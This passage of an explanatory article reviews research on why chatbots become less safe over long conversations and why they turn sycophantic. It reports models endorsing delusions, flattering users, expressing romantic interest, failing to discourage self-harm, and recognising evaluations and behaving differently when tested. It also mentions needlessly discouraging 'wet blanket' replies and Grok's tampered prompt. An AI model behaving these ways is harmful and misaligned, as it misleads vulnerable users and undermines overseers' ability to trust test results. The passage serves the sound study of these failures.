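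If every reply had the same chance of a breach, a total of 87 or 88 percent over 20 rounds would imply a chance of about 10 percent per reply, and the first breach would come a little after round 7 on average. With the scripted patients, it came later, so the risk per reply must have risen as the conversation went on. However, the script also became more demanding each round, which could explain the rise by itself. With the adaptive patients, the first breach came earlier, which means that the risk was highest near the start. The patient's messages therefore mattered more than the number of rounds.

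Many of the breaches were mild compared with the incidents in the news. Promises of certainty made up 56.5 percent of all breaches with the script and 48.5 percent with the adaptive patient, while approval of self-harm was much rarer. The researchers still consider these promises a clinical problem. For someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder, repeated reassurance brings brief relief but weakens the ability to tolerate uncertainty.

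Cheng and colleagues used a single model to create the simulated patients, set the criteria for a breach and apply those criteria. They reviewed 20 patients' logs by hand to check that recorded breaches met the criteria, but this did not test whether the patients were realistic. They also found significantly more breaches in Chinese than in English, so a figure from one language may not hold in another.

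### Real conversations, replayed

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on real chat histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, long exchanges in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. At each user message, a model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote the next reply. The researchers scored each reply but left it out of the transcript for later tests. Every model therefore faced the same history, and no model's replies could make the rest of the conversation better or worse.

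GPT-5.1 judged each reply for 16 behaviours in five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, claims about a relationship with the user, encouraging harm and discouraging harm. In earlier validation, this kind of automatic judgement agreed with human annotators about 78 percent of the time.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers gave GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before the stretch of conversation being tested. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of replies with the short history and in 41.1 percent with 350 additional messages. In the main test, which used short histories, GPT-5.4 never encouraged self-harm.

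This is better evidence of drift than a comparison between early and late turns, because the user's latest message is the same in both conditions. The additional history is not neutral padding, though. It contains more of the user's beliefs and more bad replies by the original chatbot, which the new model reads as its own. Moore and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a regression:

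y = α + β₁ × (N / 100) + β₂ × (p / 0.1) + ε.

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of earlier chatbot replies that already showed the same behaviour. β₁ estimates the effect of 100 more messages with p held fixed. Claims about a relationship rose by about 6 percentage points per 100 messages and delusional content by about 4, while discouragement of harm fell by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on encouraging harm were not distinguishable from zero.

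The absence of an effect on encouraging harm is not very informative, since GPT-5.4 hardly ever encouraged harm at any conversation length. It was sycophantic in about 21 percent of replies, however, which left plenty of room for a rise. The lack of a rise suggests that this model's sycophancy was already present with a short history rather than developing over hundreds of messages. Because the sycophancy measure averages five behaviours, some could still have increased while others decreased.

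Part of the apparent effect of length in the regression may come from content, because two conversations can have the same share of bad replies but differ in how extreme those replies were. Long histories also exist only for people who had very long chats, so a changing mix is again a problem. For two of the measures, the team therefore also plotted results for a constant set of stretches. The judge read each reply together with the messages before it, so its scoring may also have shifted with length.

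The main test, which used short histories, shows how much models differ when given the same history. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of three behaviours. Each column uses a different set of stretches of conversation, chosen because the original chatbot had shown that column's behaviour.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
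|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8 | 26.2 | 17.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

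Newer models were not always better, nor were larger ones. Among OpenAI's models, delusional content rose from 32.3 percent with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6 percent with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 made claims about a relationship twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0 percent versus 13.6 percent). Qwen3.5-9B did little harm by these measures but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

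More reasoning before the reply made little difference. For GPT-5.4, the effects were small and indistinguishable from zero. The larger Qwen model's written reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as creative writing or roleplay. All the models in the table were given the same transcripts, so conversation length cannot explain the differences between them, which suggests that they come from training.

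GPT-4o had written most of the original replies that the researchers could trace to a model, but it behaved much better when the conversations were replayed. Delusional content appeared in 50.3 percent of its new replies, compared with 86.2 percent of the originals, and sycophancy in 35.5 percent, compared with 62.2 percent. Moore and colleagues expected such a gap because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations.

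Selection can make the original rate higher than the replay rate even when the model has not changed. For example, a chatbot might endorse a delusion in half of its replies to a certain message. If researchers keep only the conversations in which it did so, the original rate is 100 percent by construction, but a replay will give about 50 percent. On this explanation, what happened to the 18 users was partly bad luck, but the model already had a high rate of such replies.

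Selection may not account for the whole gap. The original product may have used a system prompt and memories from other chats, which the replay left out. The replay also used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update whose sycophancy OpenAI traced to its training. And only 64 percent of the original replies are known to come from GPT-4o, while 26 percent came from unknown models. These data don't show how much each factor contributed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that if the product's settings mattered, the replay underestimates the rates that users met in practice.

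*DelusionEval* covers only 18 users, so it cannot show how often such behaviour occurs among ChatGPT's users in general. A replay also does not show that a newer model would have reached the same point, because a model that had answered more soberly from the start might have had a very different conversation.

### What the developers report

Anthropic's models also scored lower in conversations than on single messages in its published tests. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86 percent of scenarios with several turns. The figures were 98.7 and 78 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and 97.2 and 56 percent for the older Opus 4.1. Some of the gap is due to a stricter test, because models also lost marks in the longer scenarios for being overbearing or failing to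 ask a clarifying question. But the three models were almost level on single messages and up to 30 points apart in conversation, so a test of single messages would have missed most of the difference between them.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with its new models, show no steady improvement since then. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to its predecessor, though Sonnet 5 raised concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also from June, did somewhat worse than earlier models in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely dealt with by changing the system prompt. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in conversations of several turns, though its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. According to Anthropic, Mythos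 5.1, from September, did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversation and slightly worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests. These results compare one version with another, and a new model can match its predecessor even if both get worse from the first turn to the last.

OpenAI has reported progress on long conversations. After an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, the company reported more than 95 percent reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could be, for example, a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

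These figures seem to conflict with Moore and colleagues' *DelusionEval*, in which the later GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30 to 41 percent of replies. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. OpenAI scored replies against its own policy in conversations it had designed, while *DelusionEval* measured one protective behaviour in conversations that had already gone badly. *DelusionEval* is closer to the situation of a user deep in a delusional spiral.

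### Length without a difficult subject

If length alone made models less safe, long conversations about ordinary matters should have the same effect. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-supported study, provides the closest thing to a control group. Models stayed close to their usual persona in coding sessions but not in therapy-style conversations. Every conversation had the same 15-turn limit, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Models also moved only slightly from their usual persona when helping with writing, and the results were similar whichever of three other models played the user.

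Fifteen turns is a short conversation, and the study measured internal activity rather than harm. But *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), a study of factual accuracy, supports the same conclusion. It tested three models on yes-or-no questions placed in conversations of different lengths, and found that the effect of length depended on the model and on what filled the conversation. As misleading material accumulated in the earlier turns, Qwen2.5 became less accurate and less likely to answer that it did not know. DeepSeek's accuracy did not change under the same conditions, and it gave that answer more often.

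Models also seem to differ in how they respond to an unfolding delusion. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites earlier work by Nicholls and colleagues in which five models diverged as context accumulated. It adds that scoring one reply at a time can be misleading, because each reply may look harmless by itself while the conversation as a whole shows a person losing touch with reality.

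### Why replies get worse

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which probably act together. The simplest is that earlier concessions stay in the context and serve as precedents. Salmani and Lewis suspect that this mechanism explains their results.

Anthropic tested the effect of bad precedent by having newer models continue, from midway, real conversations in which an older Claude model had sometimes handled a user's distress badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 percent and Opus 4.1 36 percent. Bad precedent therefore influences some models much more than others, which makes susceptibility to it look like a disposition.

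The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 changed course in 10 percent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 percent and Haiku 4.5 in 37 percent. Anthropic had not filtered these conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct. The company attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, which testers sometimes found excessive.

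Studies of ordinary tasks give indirect evidence that chatbots become less safe as a conversation gets longer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 15 models did 39 percent worse on average when they received a task bit by bit, and they did not recover after going wrong. *SeDT* (2026), a follow-up, reports that a model's best runs got 16 percent worse, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. If safety became less reliable in a similar way, that would be consistent with OpenAI's hotline example.

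Earlier concessions do not fully explain the effect of conversation length, though. In the *DelusionEval* regression, longer histories had an effect even with the share of earlier bad replies held constant.

A second mechanism is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as messages accumulate, which dilutes its instructions. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, which found that models kept to an assigned persona markedly less well after only a few turns because they attended less to the prompt that defined it. *SeDT* describes a related weakness, in which models give too little attention to constraints that a user stated mid-conversation. If a company relies on its system prompt for safety, as Anthropic partly did with Mythos 5, this drift could remove some of the protection.

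But dilution of the system prompt cannot be the main cause of the drift that researchers have measured most carefully. Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt to dilute, and the models still moved away from their usual persona. Moore and colleagues replayed conversations without the original product's system prompt, and GPT-5.4 still did worse with longer histories.

Lu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the model moves away from the character it acquired in post-training. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions as themselves and in 275 assigned roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average internal activity across the roles from the average when it answered as itself. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and the model's position along it at any turn measures how close it is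 to its default character.

To test whether a model's distance from the default Assistant mattered for safety, researchers had it play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of role also made a difference. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

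An intervention gives stronger evidence that the movement is a cause. The researchers replayed several conversations with the same user messages, changing only how far the model's internal activity could move along the axis. In one of the original conversations, Qwen told a simulated user whose family was worried about her beliefs, "You're touching the edges of something real". With the limit, it answered more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama originally endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the limit it treated the messages as signs of serious distress. This evidence comes from a handful of selected cases.

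In the same study, the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. The model's position thus depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position, which complicates the idea that safety wears down gradually. A series of practical questions could move the model back. In one conversation, Qwen complied with every unethical request after the user assigned it a criminal role. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it refused the next harmful question in half of the attempts.

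If position follows the latest message, a steady drift must come largely from messages that change steadily. The fourth mechanism is therefore change in what the user writes. People disclose more as they talk, and they respond to what they read. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to real chat logs from users with delusions. A model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted far better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The analysis relies on the order and timing of messages, so it cannot exclude an outside cause that affected both the user and the chatbot, such as a worsening illness.

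The experiments differ in how they treat this loop. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user became milder as the assistant became less safe, so safety can decline without an escalating user. Cheng and colleagues' adaptive patient, by contrast, halved the time to the first breach by responding whenever the assistant showed signs of softening. *DelusionEval* fixes the user's messages in advance, which removes the loop. In a live conversation, a better reply at turn 20 might have changed what the user wrote at turn 21.

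## Is sycophancy a learned disposition?

In the *DelusionEval* replays, hundreds of additional messages did not measurably raise GPT-5.4's sycophancy, so conversation length is a poor explanation for it. Training is a more likely explanation, and it would be supported if sycophancy appeared across unrelated users and separate sessions, changed when a company changed the training, and followed the user's stated view. For example, the same model would praise an essay to someone who likes it and criticise it to someone who doesn't. By contrast, a model that has only absorbed a myth from its training text will repeat it whatever the user thinks.

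### How ratings turn into agreement

Post-training can make a model sycophantic even if nobody wants that. For example, a user might write that her sister has ignored her for a week out of jealousy. One draft reply agrees, and another points out that the sister may have other reasons. If people compare many such pairs and choose the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time, a separate network trained to predict their choices, the reward model, will tend to score agreeing replies slightly higher. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

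Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far a mild preference can carry a model. In their idealised account, training reweights the replies that the model would have given anyway:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × score),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With the usual scoring method, a 55 to 45 preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher than every correction, and the model used to agree with this user 20 percent of the time. After training it agrees 23 percent of the time if β is 1, 41 percent if β is 5 and 65 percent if β is 10. The raters' preference is equally mild in all three cases.

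By the same arithmetic, a model that already got the facts right reliably, and agreed in only one reply in a thousand, would still agree in fewer than three in a thousand at a β of 5. With real scores, however, a few agreeing replies that score exceptionally high can make agreement more likely under strong pressure, even where corrections score better on average.

Evidence on whether raters prefer agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which reply the human rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percent, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

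A later analysis at Meta makes the preference look weaker still. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded human comparisons from three datasets, including the one Sharma's team had used. In that dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public site vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

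The exceptions matter more for incidents. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment, so how strongly the data push a model towards flattery depends on who does the rating and what they see. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that if most users in a dataset are right, the raters reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn only that agreement is rewarded.

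Reward models learn some of this preference. Sharma's team tested the Claude 2 reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Shapira's team gave several public reward models questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, along with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher on the majority.

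This may explain why training has had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two forms of sycophancy declined. But some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning, so pre-training and the imitation of example replies probably contributed. Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. As the batches grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although they selected among replies rather than retraining a model.

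AI models now do some of the rating, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee's team asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

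The best-known case of this mechanism in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

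Shapira's team conjectures that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. A mistaken user brings the same mistake to the rating, while an independent rater may not share it. The team did not test this conjecture.

The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee's team later tested 14 models by placing a short profile of the user before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles were synthetic and came directly before the question, so the result makes OpenAI's suspicion plausible but doesn't establish what happened in April 2025.

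Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, gave no cause for alarm, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, even included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out. But none of the evaluations that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' positive reactions over the testers' unease and later called that the wrong decision.

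The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their feedback will do well in a trial that measures the same feedback, however large the sample.

Users may also fail to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair faulty programs with two chatbots, one that validated their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, but 71 percent reported no difference between the two, and on average they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. This small study helps explain why OpenAI's trial missed the problem, but not why the training caused it, since equal ratings would not push a model towards sycophancy.

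The problem became obvious within days of the release. In *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, the software developer Simon Willison describes a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift, an idea ChatGPT called genius. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is more worrying for a product that 500 million people used each week.

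By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The quick change to the system prompt led to a wrong diagnosis. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the launch prompt had unintended effects. Observers compared the old and new prompts and found that OpenAI had removed a line telling the model to match the user's "vibe". According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that this line was not the cause and that the new prompt was only a stopgap. Others reported that the line had been there for much longer. If so, it could not by itself explain why the behaviour changed in late April.

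### Sycophancy across unrelated users

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) offers the best published figures on how often one company's chatbot is sycophantic in ordinary use. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of these conversations, but 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships.

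Sycophancy was about four times as common in conversations about spirituality as in guidance conversations overall, among users with no connection to one another. Random error should produce similar rates across topics. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In those, Claude often agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

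Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships partly to pushback. Users challenged Claude in 21 percent of these conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. Across the study, sycophancy appeared in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. But if pushback adds 9 points to the rate in every area, the additional pushback would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a point, a small part of the difference from other areas. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in conversations about relationships, something else about the topic must matter more, perhaps that users give one-sided accounts.

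Sycophancy meets the condition of appearing across users, with two reservations about the figures. The grader was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its verdicts by hand. The conversations also came from a finished product, so the figures don't separate the effect of Claude's training from that of its system prompt.

### What happens when training changes

The GPT-4o episode comes close to a natural experiment. ChatGPT had much the same users before and after the update, but its behaviour changed with the new version. The recovery is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the system prompt before it restored the old model. OpenAI's two accounts give no sycophancy rate for either version, so the size of the change is unknown. Because the update combined several changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

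Bhattacharjee's team ran a controlled version of this test on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with an AI judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test replies, compared with 36.9 percent for the copies trained towards the opposites. The copy trained towards the value had the higher rate for all 20 values. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 at step 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

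This shows that changing only the reward can change how sycophantic a model is. But the effect was small, and the researchers had chosen the values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others. A copy trained with a neutral judge still agreed inappropriately 37.9 percent of the time, so most of this model's sycophancy did not come from the grading instructions.

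Training can also reduce sycophancy. The review by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, discussed below, cites work by Wei and colleagues that reduced it with additional training on synthetic examples. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial relationship conversations, built from the kinds of pushback that had made Claude sycophantic, with a separate copy of Claude grading the replies. When Opus 4.7 took over real conversations that had already gone wrong, its sycophancy rate on relationships was half that of Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in other areas of guidance, which suggests that the training changed a general tendency. But Anthropic had made many other changes between the two versions and does not claim to know how much this training contributed. The test also put earlier models at a disadvantage, because it used conversations in which they had failed.

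Sycophancy has continued to fall in more recent models, at least by their developers' measures. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more replies were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which Anthropic calls "wet blanket" behaviour. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a collection of benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5.

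Better scores may partly reflect models' growing ability to recognise a test. Anthropic reported that, in 43 percent of transcripts from audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether such awareness makes the model behave better or worse. If models are less sycophantic when they detect a test, a system card will understate how often users encounter sycophancy. Rates from real conversations, like those in the guidance study, are less prone to this problem.

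### Does the answer follow the user's view?

Sharma's team tested this directly on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which newer models have since replaced. The team asked the assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. In some requests the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and in others to dislike it or not to have written it. The feedback became more positive or more negative to match, although the text stayed the same. On factual questions, a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent, even though the user added "I'm really not sure".

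Moral disputes give even clearer evidence. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found that models validated whichever side's perspective they were given in a conflict. A model with a fixed but mistaken opinion would have supported the same side each time.

Some movement towards the user's view is reasonable, because a user who suggests an answer provides a little evidence for it, and a model that is unsure should take that into account. Atwell and colleagues therefore count as sycophancy only the shift beyond what a perfectly rational reader of the same evidence would make. That standard is fairer, but it requires researchers to agree on what the rational reader would conclude. The feedback requests don't seem to need this allowance, since a user's fondness for a proof has no bearing on whether it is correct.

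In the Meta tests, the models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Averaged over the 14 models, this happened in 34.2 percent of replies to those users and 14.0 percent of replies to users who seemed open to disagreement. A tendency to please would produce this difference, but the users' messages also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

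### One word for several behaviours

All these rates depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts them by what the model was catering to and whether it did so openly. The table shows how many papers cover each kind of behaviour, and a paper can be counted under more than one.

| What the reply caters to | Openly, as in agreement or praise | Indirectly, as in omission or tone |
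|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion or preference | 30 | 16 |
| The user's ability or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's emotions | 11 | 5 |

Most research on sycophancy concerns open agreement with factual mistakes, probably because this is the easiest kind to score. Harmful conversations often involve other kinds, such as telling an isolated user how perceptive he is or leaving out the one fact that would worry him. A chatbot could do either and still pass most of these tests.

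Changing the definition of sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. OpenAI reported designing GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, but tests with ELEPHANT found it still substantially sycophantic when giving personal advice. These findings can both be true, but neither can be compared directly with Anthropic's 9 percent, which comes from a grader that assessed pushback, consistency, proportionate praise and frankness together.

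Experts disagree about the boundaries of sycophancy too. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 of them, and 94.3 percent agreed that it is a significant problem in current AI systems. They largely agreed that it includes open flattery and siding with a user's claims, even when the model does the latter through selective framing. But they were divided over whether it includes a soft tone or avoiding criticism, which can be hard to distinguish from kindness.

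The different behaviours may also have different causes inside the model. Ye's team cites work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could increase or reduce sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately by changing a model's internal activity. If the two are separate, "sycophancy" covers several dispositions, and a company that reduces one may not reduce the others. Sharma's mixed results during training are consistent with this.

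### A tendency to please or a missing ability?

A consistent error can come from a missing ability rather than a tendency to please. Suppose a man writes that he has hardly slept for five days, has never felt better and is about to put his savings into an invention, and a chatbot congratulates him. It may have favoured agreement, or it may have failed to recognise the signs of mania and treated him like any other excited inventor. A model that cannot recognise mania would make the same mistake with every such user, across sessions, until its training changed. Recurrence across sessions and persistence until retraining therefore cannot rule out a missing ability. Of the three kinds of evidence, only whether the reply follows the user's view helps to separate the two explanations.

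Existing safety tests often don't show whether sycophancy is a learned disposition. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* describes an evaluation that checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules in conversations where the user may have delusions, psychosis or mania. A failure shows that the reply broke the rules, but not whether the model missed the signs or recognised them and went along with the user anyway.

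Studies of sycophancy usually try to rule out ordinary mistakes. Shapira's definition excludes mistakes that a model makes even when the user expresses no view. Sharma's team found failures that missing knowledge cannot explain. They first checked that each assistant could say who wrote 15 famous poems, then presented the poems with the wrong poet's name and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting it. In another test, the user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

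The same approach would work for mania, with psychiatrists to supply the correct answers. An experimenter could use the man's message in four ways:

1. Present it as a stranger's message and ask the model what it notices about the writer. This measures recognition. The question should not mention mania, because the word itself would be a hint.
2. Send it as the user's own message, with his enthusiasm for the plan.
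3. Send it with the same symptoms, but have the user doubt the plan and ask whether something is wrong.
4. Send the enthusiastic version again with a note that the writer is probably manic.

Suppose one model detects the warning signs in 20 percent of the stranger's messages. It endorses the plan about 70 percent of the time whether the user is enthusiastic or doubtful, but only 10 percent of the time when given the note. This model lacks the ability to recognise mania. A second model detects the signs 95 percent of the time, and endorses the plan in 60 percent of replies to the enthusiastic user but 5 percent of replies to the doubtful one. The note hardly changes its replies. This model has a tendency to please. A third might detect the signs when asked about a stranger but miss them in ordinary conversation, and improve as soon as it gets the note. This model has the ability but does not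 use it, so it should not be called sycophantic.

The design is imperfect because a user's doubt is also evidence about his condition and could make the signs easier to recognise. The note helps by giving the model the diagnosis while the user remains enthusiastic.

Bo and colleagues built a similar tendency into one of their two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same analysis of the student's misconceptions before replying. One still validated the misconceptions, so a chatbot can have the relevant information and still agree with a user who is wrong. However, this tendency came from the researchers' instructions, not from training.

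Missing ability and the tendency to please can reinforce each other. In Shapira's model, training has most room to increase agreement where the original model is unsure of the answer, and almost none where it is confident. Raters' knowledge also matters. When Sharma's team asked them to choose between a persuasive false reply and a helpful correction, crowd workers chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. If raters cannot recognise mania in a transcript, they may reward a reply that congratulates the user, and so teach the model to agree.

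## When does the cause lie in product settings or in the user's conduct?

Random error, drift and disposition are all causes within the model. But a harmful reply can also result from how the company wrote the system prompt, assigned requests to servers or decided what its trainers should reward, or from what the user was trying to do. In any of these cases, the transcript can look like a failure of the model.

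### Changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

xAI traced the replies to an edit. At about 3:15 that morning, somebody had changed the bot's prompt so that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called this an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks on employees' edits and, as IT-Online reported, began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could review every change.

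When one topic suddenly appears in answers to unrelated questions, an edited instruction is a likelier cause than a disposition. A disposition concerning South African politics, for example, should not show up in an answer about baseball. Timing alone is weaker evidence. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and that xAI did not clarify whether the same edit was responsible. The company had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February.

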